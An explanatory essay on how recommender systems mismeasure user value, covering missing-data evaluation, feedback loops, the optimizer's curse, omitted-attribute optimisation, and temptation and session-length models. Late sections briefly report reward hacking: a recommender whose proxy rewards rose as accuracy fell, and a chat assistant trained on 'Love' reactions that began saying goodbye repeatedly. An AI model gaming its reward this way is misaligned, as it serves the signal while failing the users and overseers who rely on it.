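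*KuaiRec* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an almost complete table of users' reactions to videos on the app Kuaishou. The researchers selected 1,411 users and 3,327 videos for which few reactions were missing, then inserted the missing videos into the users' feeds over 15 days. The finished table is 99.6% full, and the remaining gaps come from users who had blocked certain creators. The researchers then hid parts of the table and used the rest to compare eight recommenders, four of which also ask users what they want. When the visible part favoured popular or well-liked videos, the ranking of the recommenders changed. Filling the gaps with predicted values corrected the ranking only in some cases.

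*On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) used the same table to check the test most researchers rely on, which hides some recorded interactions and scores a model on how well it predicts them. The paper ranked 123 model configurations by this test and by the nearly complete table. The rank correlation was negative under every test design, ranging from −0.17 to −0.59. At −0.59, a model that beats another in the usual test has only about a 20% chance of also beating it on the nearly complete table. On film data, where 51 people had said how much they wanted to see each of a pool of films, the correlation was positive but weak, reaching 0.29 for short lists and 0.43 for long ones.

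Unrepresentative data may not fully explain the reversal. Parajuli and colleagues note that some of their models treated the share of a video watched as if it were a star rating, and that they could not split the KuaiRec data by time. Still, the finding is a serious reason for caution about published comparisons between recommenders, most of which use the ordinary test.

A nearly complete table is too hard to collect often. *KuaiRand* (2022) describes an easier approach, in which Kuaishou inserted randomly chosen videos into normal feeds for two weeks without telling users and recorded 12 kinds of response. Random selection keeps the recommender from influencing which of these videos users see, but for some kinds of response, users still determine whether their opinion is recorded. The app records viewing time whatever the user thinks of a video, but it records a "like" only if the user decides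 to tap.

### Honest ratings from people who chose for themselves

Averages can mislead even if everybody honestly rates what they try. Schmit and Riquelme (2018), in *Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems*, model a site designed to learn the quality of each item. Each user also has private reasons for liking some items, such as wanting a hotel near a particular conference. Users add the site's score to their private preference, pick the item with the highest total and report how much they liked it.

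Suppose there are 100 hotels, and each traveller has a 2% chance of having a private reason to like any given hotel, which adds one point to their rating. The top-ranked hotel attracts everyone who has no private reason to choose another. Lower-ranked hotels attract only people with a private reason, so their ratings all include the extra point. If the best hotel has a quality of 0.9 and ranks first, its average rating approaches 1.03, because only 13% of its guests had a private reason. A hotel with a quality of 0.1 approaches 1.10 and overtakes it.

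Schmit and Riquelme prove that in this model the averages are inconsistent, meaning they don't converge on the true qualities however many ratings arrive. Some fraction of users keeps choosing the wrong item indefinitely. The proof assumes that private preferences are either present or absent and that the items' qualities are not too far apart, but simulations with three other distributions of preferences showed the same pattern. One remedy they suggest is to ask users how an item compared with their expectations, which would cancel out the private preference. They didn't test this on real users, and it has no equivalent for clicks.

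In a simulation of matrix factorisation with 2,000 users and 500 items, a model trained on ratings of random items came closest to perfect recommendations. A model trained on what users chose when they already had perfect recommendations did barely better than no recommendations. A good recommender can therefore produce poor training data for its successor, because it leaves almost no record of how people respond to items it didn't recommend.

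### Today's estimates decide tomorrow's data

Most recommenders learn from data that an earlier version helped to create. An item that the earlier version overestimated is shown widely and gets many responses, while one it underestimated gets few or none, like the niche genre in the shrinkage example. The next version trains on these responses as if users had chosen freely. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) found that the preferences such models infer for an item can depend on how often the system had shown it and on what else was on offer at the time.

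Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, made an early attempt to separate users' tastes from the recommender's influence with nothing but a table of ratings. Their starting point is

observed ratings = true preferences + the recommender's contribution

The contribution consists of ratings that people gave because they followed a recommendation, and the recommendation depended on earlier observed ratings. Finding out who followed which recommendation would take interviews, so the model replaces this with a single probability, α. It also assumes that the effect fades with every round of the loop. The table of ratings then breaks down into patterns, such as a tendency for the same people to like a group of horror films, and each pattern has a strength. If the true strength is s, the observed strength is

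s/(1 − αs²)

With α = 1, a pattern of strength 0.1 stays at about 0.1, one of 0.5 becomes 0.67, and one of 0.9 becomes 4.7. The loop greatly magnifies strong patterns but hardly changes weak ones, so a minority taste looks even more marginal in the data than it is. Solving the equation for s recovers the true strengths.

Sinha and colleagues used the result to score how far a recommender had influenced each of 12 datasets. Two sets of joke ratings, from a site without a recommender, scored 0.04 and 0.05. Netflix scored 0.27, and three successively larger MovieLens datasets scored 0.28, 0.30 and 0.38. This order is plausible, but a set of wine ratings scored 0.16, and the researchers suspected this was because many drinkers judge some features, such as a wine's age, alike. The method may therefore count shared taste as influence. Influence is also not always harmful, since a recommendation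 can lead someone to a film they love.

Researchers have used simulations to study how the loop affects users' utility. In the best-known study, *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Allison Chaney, Brandon Stewart and Barbara Engelhardt gave 100 simulated users ten new items at every step. They tested four kinds of recommender, along with random recommendations and ideal ones based on true utility. They trained each recommender either once at the halfway point or repeatedly at every step after the first ten.

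They then paired each user with the most similar other user and measured the overlap in what the two had consumed. People with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, so they compared this figure with the overlap under ideal recommendations. After a single round of training, users became slightly too similar and then drifted back. With repeated training, the excess overlap kept growing, but utility did not rise with it. Users whose behaviour became most like that of the user they were paired with tended to get the least utility.

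The simulated users knew on average 98% of an item's value before choosing it, so a recommender could add little. The lack of a gain in utility is therefore less surprising than the growing similarity. Tastes also stayed fixed in the simulation, so any effects of changing tastes would be additional; these are covered in "What happens when users and their tastes respond to the system?". In a preliminary trial, weighting the data to account for earlier recommendations raised utility and reduced the excess similarity.

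### Measuring what would have happened instead

The advice from that study was to record what the recommender was doing alongside what users did. Netflix now does this in several systems. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a component that sometimes varies what it shows and logs the probability of each choice. Netflix therefore knows these probabilities, called propensities, and doesn't have to estimate them from behaviour.

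Netflix uses these logs to estimate how much engagement it would lose if it removed a title and the recommender showed the next-best one instead. If 10% of people who see a title in a certain position play it, and 9% would have played the replacement, the title adds only one percentage point. To estimate the rate without the title, Netflix uses the occasions when the title was the system's first choice for someone but the system happened to show its second choice, and weights each occasion by the inverse of its logged probability.

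Netflix calculates the total value of each row of titles on its homepage by multiplying the gain when the row is available by the share of cases in which it is available. A row that adds two points for 5% of people has the same total value as one that adds a tenth of a point for everyone. Keeping the two factors separate lets curators see that the first row is much better for its audience. Netflix self-normalises the estimates and clips propensities at 0.0001, so one observation can still have a weight of up to 10,000. It requires at least 100 observations per row.

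Netflix checked the method against 11 experiments in which it had removed rows for some users. The estimates explained 82% of the variation in the measured effects, which is strong evidence that the weighting works when a company knows its propensities. But the estimates and the measured effects are both about engagement, so the check can reveal estimation error but not proxy error. Netflix also tracks the estimates over time. In one case, the estimate for one title dropped suddenly while those for similar titles held steady, and engineers found that the system had been misattributing the positive responses used to train its model.

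## Why does choosing the highest estimate make the error worse?

Even if a platform corrected its data so well that its estimates were right on average for every item, the items it showed would still be worth less on average than their estimates. A recommender shows whatever has the highest estimate, and an estimate can be highest because the item is good or because its error happens to be large and positive. Usually both are partly true. This effect is called the optimizer's curse, and *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes it for decisions in general.

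*Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) gives a small example. Users click on each of two adverts half the time. For each advert, a model independently predicts either 0.6 or 0.4 with equal probability, so its predictions are right on average. The system picks the advert with the higher prediction, which is 0.6 unless both predictions are 0.4. The average prediction for the chosen advert is therefore ¾ × 0.6 + ¼ × 0.4 = 0.55, which is 0.05 above the true click rate entirely because the system chooses the higher prediction.

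The effect is strongest when the options are nearly equal. If three options have the same true value and the noise in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. If the true values are one unit apart, the best option more often has the highest estimate, and the overestimate falls to 0.54. At three units apart, it is 0.07. These figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) published after finding an error in their simulation. The original paper gave 0.22 for a spacing of one unit, so the overestimate shrinks more slowly with spacing than they first reported.

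### A thousand items

Suppose a catalogue has 1,000 items, and their true utilities to one user follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The system's estimate for each item is the true utility plus independent noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. A system that knew the true utilities would show the best item, whose utility would average about 3.24.

The estimates are more spread out than the utilities. Variances add, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √(1 + 4) = √5, and the highest of them averages √5 × 3.24 = 7.25. To find out how much of this is real, take all the items with a given estimate û. Their average utility is

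E[u | û] = û × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

where τ² is the variance of the true utilities and σ² is the variance of the noise. Here the fraction is 1/5. Noise makes up four-fifths of the variance in the estimates, so on average it also makes up four-fifths of any item's lead over the rest. This holds for every value of û, including the highest, so the item the system shows is worth 7.25/5 = 1.45.

| Noise (standard deviation) | Top estimate | True utility of that item | Overestimate | Utility loss |
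|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 5.80 | 1.79 |
| 0.5 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| 0 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 0 | 0 |

The utility loss is 3.24 minus the true utility of the item shown. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing between treatments after an experiment, notes that researchers have used "winner's curse" for different quantities. One is the top estimate minus the true value of the chosen option, which is 5.80 in the first row. Another is the top estimate minus the true value of the best option, which is 4.01. The second is smaller by the utility loss, so a company that uses the second measure leaves out the part of the error that hurts its users.

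*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a general formula for the overestimate, which produces the same 5.80 and 0.72. The formula uses the variance of the score's whole error, including both estimation error and proxy error. Suppose that of the noise variance of 4 in the example, 3 is estimation error and 1 is proxy error unrelated to the item's utility. Unlimited data of the same kind would remove the estimation error, but the top estimate would still average 4.58 for an item worth 2.29, and the user would still lose 0.95.

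In this model, with noise of 2, the overestimate grows from 2.75 with a catalogue of ten items to 8.70 with a million. Users are still better off with the larger catalogue. The actual utility of the item shown rises from 0.69 to 2.18, because a high estimate is still some evidence of quality.

### Why items with little feedback win

Noise is rarely the same for every item. If one rating has noise of 2, the average of 16 ratings has noise of 2/√16 = 0.5. Suppose 500 of the items have one rating each, the other 500 have 16 each, and the system ranks them all by average rating. More than 99.9% of the time, the top item will have only one rating. On average, its estimate will be 6.79 and its true utility will be 1.36.

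The leading item in the other group has an estimate of only 3.40 but is worth 2.72. The system therefore had enough information to show the user something twice as good, but it treated an average of one rating as if it were as reliable as an average of 16.

Advertising systems face a similar problem. Fan and colleagues point out that these systems train only on adverts that won earlier auctions, while the candidates include many that nobody has ever seen. On a large set of real advertising data, a modern neural network's predictions for the selected adverts were consistently off by more than 3%. This error is far smaller than the one in the example above, perhaps because such a model has a great deal of data and shares what it learns between similar adverts. It still matters commercially because companies use these predictions to bid for advertising space and may overcharge their clients.

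Fan and colleagues propose a correction that pulls all the scores towards their average by the same factor. This leaves the ranking unchanged, so it makes the bids more accurate without changing which adverts people see.

### Does shrinkage remove the curse?

To correct the overestimate, Smith and Winkler propose ranking items by posterior mean. This is the best estimate of an item's value after combining its feedback with a prior, which is an assumption about how values are distributed. With normal distributions, this is the shrinkage described earlier. When every item has noise of 2, the system divides every estimate by five. The top estimate becomes 1.45, which is what the item is worth on average, so the overestimate disappears.

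Dividing every estimate by five doesn't help the user, because it doesn't change the order of the items. The system still shows the same item, and the user still loses 1.79. Only better information about the items could reduce that loss.

Shrinkage does help in the mixed catalogue, where the system multiplies estimates based on one rating by 0.2 and those based on 16 ratings by 0.8. An item with 16 ratings then almost always ranks first, and the average utility of the item shown doubles from 1.36 to 2.72. The best of the items with one rating has a true utility of 3.04 on average, but the system can't identify it.

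All of this depends on the prior being right. Suppose the system assumes that true utilities have a standard deviation of 2 when it is really 1. If every item has noise of 2, the system only halves the estimates. The top estimate then averages 3.62 while that item's true utility averages 1.45, so the system again overestimates, by 2.17. In the mixed catalogue, the mistake also changes the ranking. An item with one rating now ranks first about 64% of the time, and the average utility of the item shown falls from 2.72 to about 2.0.

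A platform can't easily check its prior, because it observes utility only through the same noisy and selective feedback. A good score on past data is weak evidence that the prior is right. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a regularised model has a very low average error on historical data because its bias is confined to a treatment that people rarely received. An optimiser that can choose any treatment can then select on this bias and report improvements that don't exist. The equivalent in a recommender would be a kind of item that it has rarely shown to a certain kind of user.

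### Pessimistic scoring

*Pessimistic Decision-Making for Recommender Systems* (2023), by Jeunen and Goethals, starts from this difficulty. They accept that posterior means remove the curse if the prior and the model are right, but think this is unrealistic for a working recommender. They propose ranking items by a cautious estimate instead:

score = posterior mean − α × posterior standard deviation

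The constant α sets how heavily the system penalises uncertainty. Their illustration has three items and a prior equivalent to having already seen one click in four showings. The last column below uses α = 1.

| Item | Clicks | Raw click rate | Posterior mean | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 2 | 50% | 33% | 16% |
| 2 | 3 of 7 | 43% | 36% | 22% |
| 3 | 33 of 93 | 35% | 35% | 30% |

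Each scoring method ranks a different item highest. The first item has the highest raw rate, based on two showings. The second has the highest posterior mean, by about one percentage point. The third has the highest pessimistic score, because 93 showings leave little doubt about its click rate.

Jeunen and Goethals tested pessimistic scoring in a simulated online shop, where they knew the true click probabilities. In one setting, with 250 products and training data from a system that never showed products at random, ranking by the posterior mean produced a click rate of 1.6%, but the model had predicted about 6.8%. They had already regularised the model and tuned the amount of regularisation on held-back data, so ordinary shrinkage was not enough to prevent the overestimate. Pessimistic scoring removed it and raised the click rate by 28%. Across all their settings, pessimistic scoring improved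 on the posterior mean by an average of 16%.

The gains were largest when there was little training data, there were many products, and the earlier system's choices had involved little randomness. When that system had chosen products entirely at random, pessimism made no significant difference to the click rate, because every product was about equally uncertain and subtracting a similar amount from each barely changed the order. The simulations had at most 250 products, while a large service may have hundreds of thousands. They are good evidence that pessimism can reduce the harm from estimation error, but because they measured clicks, they provide no evidence about proxy error.

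If the posterior were correct, pessimism would make recommendations worse, because the posterior mean would by definition be the best available forecast. In the table, pessimism gives up a point of expected click rate to avoid uncertainty. It protects against a wrong model, but too much of it makes recommendations worse. Jeunen and Goethals note that a large enough α will always reduce the overestimate to zero or below, without any guarantee that users click more.

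Pessimism also makes underestimates harder to correct, because the system gets no feedback on items it doesn't show, as with the niche genre earlier. Methods designed for learning therefore add a bonus for uncertainty instead, as we discuss in "Can a system learn more by showing users things it is unsure about?". The bonus helps a new film or an obscure musician, whereas pessimism penalizes them on top of the penalty from shrinkage.

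Jeunen and Goethals think the right choice depends on how soon the system can learn from what it shows. Optimism helps if the system updates after every click, and pessimism helps if it must rely on a fixed set of old data. Most platforms are somewhere in between. They face a conflict because the items with the least feedback are the ones whose estimates are most likely to be badly wrong, and also the ones for which another observation would be most informative.

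### When the score leaves something out

So far the errors have been random, and the highest-scoring item has still been better than average. A score that omits something users care about can do more damage, because raising the score may reduce what it omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this case mathematically.

In their model, a designer cares about several attributes of the world, and more of each is always better. The designer gives the system a score that depends on only some of them. The attributes compete for a limited resource, so lowering one frees some of that resource to raise another. The system then keeps raising its score toward the highest value it can reach.

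As long as an attribute omitted from the score is above its minimum, the system can increase the score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resource to raise an attribute that the score includes. So if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum.

The minimum might be tolerable, but the main theorem gives the conditions under which it is a disaster. For any level of utility, however low, the theorem requires the set of feasible states of the world that are at least that good to be closed and bounded. This means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns are enough to ensure this, under some further technical conditions. If at least one omitted attribute can also fall far enough, optimising the score eventually takes utility below the chosen level, whichever attributes the designer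 left out and whatever route the system takes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommender. Its designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and limited attention keeps the sum of their squares at or below 100. The score includes only revenue and engagement quality, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

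Suppose the feed starts with revenue and quality at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, and the system raises revenue and quality together, which lowers diversity and well-being.

| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score | Designer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

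For the first half of the steps, the score is a good guide to utility. After that, utility falls while the score continues to rise. The last step raises the score by only 0.14 but lowers utility by nearly 2.

The utility in this example is the designer's, and it includes ad revenue, which a user presumably does not want. If we leave revenue out, utility starts at 15, peaks at 15.8 when engagement quality is about 3.2, and ends at 7.1. The user would want the system to stop well before the designer would, and ends up much worse off than at the start.

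The loss in this example is limited, unlike the loss in the theorem. The resource limit counts the square of each attribute, so pushing diversity below zero would use attention instead of freeing it, and the decline stops at 14.1. The loss can be unlimited only if lowering an omitted attribute always frees some resources, however low the attribute already is.

### Stopping in time

One remedy in the paper is to forbid the system from changing the omitted attributes, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. But the designer then has to identify everything the system should leave alone. Fixing the attributes can also prevent improvement. In the first row of the table, with diversity and well-being fixed at 7, revenue and quality cannot rise, so utility stays at 16 instead of reaching 20.

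The other remedy is for the designer to keep revising the score so that it contains the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resource. At the start of the example, a little more revenue or quality adds seven times as much utility per unit as a little more diversity or well-being, so the original score is the right one. When all four reach 5, they add equal utility per unit and the system should stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this method improves utility at every step, provided the system moves slowly enough between revisions and gives up an omitted attribute only to increase one in the score. The two remedies can be combined by letting the system trade only the attributes that add the most and the least utility per unit against each other, while the rest stay fixed. This combination leads to the best possible state.

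Both remedies require someone to know the current values of the omitted attributes. In the model, the designer sees the whole state of the world before each revision. Real platforms usually leave well-being out of the score because nobody can measure it reliably, so the designer may not notice that it has started to fall.

Real platforms also differ from the model in ways that make the theorem less alarming. The theorem describes a system that gets as close as it can to its maximum score, which no recommender does with imperfect predictions and a finite catalogue. Platforms also change their scores, as X did when it cut the weight on replies. A better recommendation model may find items that improve revenue, quality and well-being together, so platforms may not yet have to trade one for another. And if the feed gets bad enough, people leave and revenue falls. The score then reflects some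 of the harm it had omitted, though perhaps only after that harm has lasted for some time.

The theorem therefore gives good reason to expect a peak in actual utility, but a platform can't use it to determine whether its feed has passed that peak. A platform that tracks only its score would see the score rise steadily both before and after the peak.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", the wording used in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how AI models exploit flawed objectives. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four processes that the law covers: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial (listed in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, 2026).

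The optimizer's curse is the regressional kind, in which selecting for a high score also selects for a high error. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is closest to the extremal kind, in which a relationship that held over the ordinary range no longer holds at the extremes. Stronger selection in the thousand-item example makes the estimates less accurate but still gives the user better items, whereas stronger optimisation in the four-attribute example eventually makes the user worse off.

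Random errors can also make the user worse off if a few of them are enormous. In the earlier catalogue with noise of 0.5, fake clicks might corrupt some of the scores. If one item in a thousand, on average, has a corrupted score of 20 that is unrelated to its utility, any such item ranks first, and it is worth 0 on average. With 100 items, there are usually no corrupted scores, and the user gets 2.0 on average. That average falls to 1.1 with 1,000 items and to almost exactly 0 with 10,000. The benefit of a larger catalogue in the earlier example therefore depended on the errors following a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare.

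AI researchers call it over-optimisation when improving a proxy first improves the true objective and then harms it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies this definition to chatbots. *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025) looked for a similar pattern in a recommender trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a high reward. Some versions were rewarded using proxies, such as how similar in meaning a recommended item was to the one the user chose. These rewards kept rising even when the recommendations were becoming less accurate. A reward based directly on how the model ranked the user's chosen item gave the best results.

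The experiment is a clear case of a proxy diverging from its target in a recommender, but the target, accuracy in predicting recorded choices, is itself a proxy for utility. The experiment shows that a system can over-optimise one proxy as judged by a better one. It leaves open whether the better proxy would also fail if optimised hard enough. Training on simulated users may carry a similar risk. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) warns that recommenders trained this way may learn to exploit quirks of the simulator and then do badly with real people, though it does not test this.

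*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a chat assistant partly to earn "Love" reactions, an engagement signal much like those in a feed. Users had often given these reactions to friendly goodbyes. The share of responses containing the word "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% when the reactions had a moderate weight in training, and to 2.8% when they had a strong one. Only the version trained with the strong weight began to say goodbye repeatedly. Trying different weights was an effective way to limit the problem, but no one could have told from the reactions alone which weight was too high.

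## Can behaviour alone show what a user values?

Even a perfect forecast of a user's behaviour is useful only with a theory that connects behaviour to value. The standard theory in economics is revealed preference, which holds that if a person could have had either of two things and chose the first, they value the first more. The random utility model puts this idea into a form researchers can fit to data.

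### What a choice identifies

In the random utility model, the utility of an option on a given occasion is V + ε. V is the part that stays the same from one occasion to the next, and ε is a random part, such as the person's mood that evening. The person picks the option with the highest total. Under the most common assumption about the random part, the probability of choosing option 1 over option 2 is

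1/(1 + e^−(V₁ − V₂))

Someone who picks thrillers over comedies 73% of the time therefore has a V that is 1 higher for thrillers.

The formula contains only the difference between the two values. The same is true of McFadden's choice model, a widely used version, in which only relative differences among the utilities matter, according to the documentation of the statistics software Stata. Values of 1 and 0 produce the same choices as 101 and 100, or −4 and −5, so choices can't show whether the user loved the chosen film or only found it less boring than the other. The unit is also arbitrary. Doubling V and ε together changes no choice, so researchers set the unit by fixing the spread of the random part. Economists say that choices identify utility only up to location and scale.

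To rank items, a recommender needs only the order in which the user values them. If closing the app counts as one of the options, zero utility can be defined as the value of whatever the user would do instead. But a single click shows only that the user preferred an item to the others on the screen, not by how much. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) finds that ranking by engagement can greatly reduce users' utility even when they pick the best option on offer.

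The model also assumes that people choose what they value. If they don't, choices identify something else.

### Two users with the same clicks

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item two attributes for each user. Enrichment, u, is what the user gets from the item, which corresponds to latent utility. Temptation, v, is an appeal that affects the choice without adding to the value. The user picks the item with the highest

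choice score = λu + (1 − λ)v

where λ is the weight the user puts on value when choosing. Take two users, Ann and Ben, who repeatedly choose between gossip videos and documentaries.

| User | λ | Gossip: u, v | Documentary: u, v | Choice scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 3, 4 | 2, 2 | 3 and 2 |
| Ben | 0.25 | 1, 4 | 3, 2 | 3.25 and 2.25 |

Ann and Ben both have a choice score that is 1 higher for gossip. If we add the same random noise as before, each picks gossip about 73% of the time. A recommender that learns from clicks therefore ranks gossip first for both. This is right for Ann, but Ben loses 2 units of utility whenever he gets gossip instead of a documentary.

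More clicks or a larger catalogue would not reveal what Ben values, because whatever the options, he behaves exactly like someone who feels no temptation and values every item at Ben's choice score. Statisticians call such a quantity unidentifiable, meaning that different values of it would produce the same data, however much data there is. Ben's loss all comes from proxy error.

Anwar and colleagues separate the two attributes by adding ratings. They assume that people give more weight to value when they rate an item than when they choose one, because rating takes more reflection. If the weight in ratings is λ′, a little algebra gives

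u = rating score + k × (rating score − choice score), with k = (1 − λ′)/(λ′ − λ)

Suppose λ′ is 0.75 for Ben. His ratings then favour documentaries by 1, while his choices favour gossip by 1. With k = 0.5, the estimated difference in value is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, which is correct. Ratings alone would give the right order but only half the difference, because temptation affects them too.

The correction depends on weights that nobody observes. In their simulations, Anwar and colleagues estimate these weights together with everything else, but for real film ratings they assume temptation has no effect, which makes k zero. The section "How far can a few explicit answers correct the estimate?" covers what such answers can add in practice.

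### An impulsive and a deliberate part

The best-known model of this problem is about how long people stay on a platform. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) assumes that the platform only wants its users to be happy, so any harm comes from misreading them. The paper compares the platform to a party host who refills the crisp bowl because the guests emptied it, when some of them were hoping it would be taken away.

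The user in the model scrolls through a feed one item at a time, and has a deliberate part and an impulsive part. While the deliberate part still wants more, each item is worth v̄ to it on average. After each item, it still wants more with probability q. Otherwise it has had enough, and later items are worth nothing to it. For every item, the user also gives up W, the value of what they could have been doing instead.

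Each item has probability p of hooking the user's impulsive part. When it does, the user moves on to the next item without deciding whether to continue. The deliberate part can end the session only after an item that fails to hook the impulsive part. Kleinberg and colleagues call q the span of the content and p its moreishness.

A session therefore has two phases. The deliberate part wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v̄ − W from each. The user then sits through another p/(1 − p) items on average and loses W on each. Adding the phases gives the expected session length T and the expected utility S:

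T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The deliberate part also decides whether to open the app. It takes the impulsive part into account and doesn't open it if S would be negative.

Let v̄ be 3, W be 1 and q be 0.75, so the user wants four items per session. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness p | Unwanted items | Session length T | Utility S |
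|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 0.875 | 7 | 11 | 1 |
| 0.9 | – | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, engagement peaks exactly where utility reaches zero. Here that happens at p = 8/9, with sessions of 12 items. Just before that point, the user spends a long time on the app and gets almost nothing from it. A platform that treats longer sessions as a sign of happier users would see steady improvement until the user left. The user in the fourth row averages 11 items per session and gets a utility of 1. Someone who wanted all 11 items and wasn't hooked would have the same average session but get a utility of 22.

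A full record of session lengths wouldn't show what a user values either. Swapping p and q leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged, because the length of each phase depends on the same kind of repeated chance. A session with q = 0.75 and p = 0.5 averages five items and is worth 7, while swapping the two values keeps the average at five but reduces the worth to 1. The value v̄ doesn't appear in the formula for T, and affects behaviour only through the decision to visit.

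### When more engagement is good news

Moreish content is often better too. Another of the paper's examples has an item's value rise with its moreishness, so that v̄ = 3 + p, and keeps the other numbers the same. Utility then rises from 8 at p = 0 to a peak of 9 at p = 0.5, where sessions average five items. Engagement doesn't peak until p is about 0.92, when sessions average nearly 16 items and utility has fallen to zero. As in the last section's four-attribute example, raising the proxy also raises utility at first.

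Kleinberg and colleagues then show that the most engaging content can be worse for the user than the best available content for only two reasons. It can be more moreish, or it can have a longer span and a lower value per item. The second can happen even when the user isn't impulsive. For example, suppose we subtract 1 per video for the viewer's time. Someone with a leaking tap may get a value of 5 from one short video, for a net utility of 4. A series that averages four videos worth 1.5 each holds the viewer four times as long, but gives a net utility of only 2.

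If neither can happen much, maximising engagement is nearly harmless. Suppose no content has p above 0.05, every item's average value is within 0.1 of 3, and sessions under the best content would average four items. The paper's bound then limits the loss to about 0.96, compared with a utility of around 8. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling. Nobody has measured p and q on a real platform, so we can't use the model to estimate how much of a typical feed is like this.

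Users differ in their alternatives, so some quit sooner than others. In the first example, raising p from 0.5 to 0.875 lengthens sessions from 5 items to 11 for users who stay, but drives away everyone whose alternative is worth between about 1.1 and 2.4 per item. Longer sessions among fewer users are therefore a warning sign, which a platform will miss if it averages only over those who visit.

Changes to the interface can also help show what users value. A suggested break has little effect on someone who wants to continue, but gives someone who is merely hooked a chance to leave. If many people leave at the break, the content is probably moreish. Similarly, if autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish. Both inferences use only behavioural data, but they also rely on an assumption about how breaks and autoplay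 affect people. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the data alone can't supply this assumption.

### Choosing by expected enjoyment

Even people with no impulsive side would sometimes choose badly, because they have to choose before they know what an item is like. Suppose a user expects to give one film four stars and another three, but would actually give them 2.5 and 4.5 after watching. The user picks the first film and misses out on two stars' worth of enjoyment. Asking beforehand which film the user wanted wouldn't have helped, because the user would have answered from the same expectations.

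*The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2024) reports users' expectations about films, collected on the film site MovieLens from March 2023 to May 2024. A row on the homepage showed each user eight films. For a film they hadn't seen, users could enter the rating they expected to give it and how sure they were. People were more likely to watch films they expected to like, and less likely to watch films they were unsure about. They were also surer about popular films.

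An unwatched film may be one the user knows they would dislike or one they can't judge, and viewing records look the same in both cases. An obscure film that the user would love is at a disadvantage even if the recommender shows it. The recommender can change this because recommendations also affect what people expect, as Aridor and colleagues found in an earlier experiment on the site. A recommendation can attract viewers by correcting their expectations or by inflating them, and play counts alone can't distinguish the two.

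The optimizer's curse applies to users as well, so someone who picks the most promising of many uncertain films tends to be disappointed. The size of this disappointment on MovieLens is unknown. Aridor and colleagues test whether people's expectations predict what they watch, but don't compare those expectations with the ratings people gave afterwards.

This error needs a different remedy from temptation. Better previews and honest titles would help the user who misjudged the two films, but not Ben, who already knows what gossip videos are like. Later behaviour is also better evidence of mistaken expectations than of temptation, because a disappointed viewer may switch off after ten minutes, while a tempted viewer may watch to the end.

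### Do people return to what they value?

If the length of a visit is misleading, the decision to come back may be better evidence, since people have time to think before they make it. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, only the deliberate part of the user makes this decision. The Netflix study in the first section relied on a similar idea when it linked better retention to greater consumer welfare.

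Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, build a full method on return visits. They allow for impulsive returns too, and assume that the effect of impulse fades faster than the effect of value. Their model is a Hawkes process, which seismologists also use for aftershocks: each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. A user's rate of visits at time t is

rate(t) = μ + sum over past visits of (α₁β₁e^−β₁s + α₂β₂e^−β₂s)

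Here μ is a constant base rate and s is the time since the past visit. α₁ is the average number of further visits that a session triggers through impulse, and β₁ is the speed at which that effect fades. α₂ and β₂ are the corresponding quantities for value. Both α's depend on what the user saw. The method averages the feature lists of the session's items, then multiplies that average by a list of the user's impulsive tastes for α₁ and, separately, by a list of their considered tastes for α₂. Once it has estimated both taste lists, the recommender ranks items by the considered tastes alone.

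In most of the simulations, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1. If the unit of time is a day and both α's are equal, impulse has four times the effect of value immediately after a session. The two effects are equal after about 11 hours. The effect of value is five times as large after a day and about a hundred times as large after two. So a return is probably impulsive if it comes within the hour and probably not if it comes two days later.

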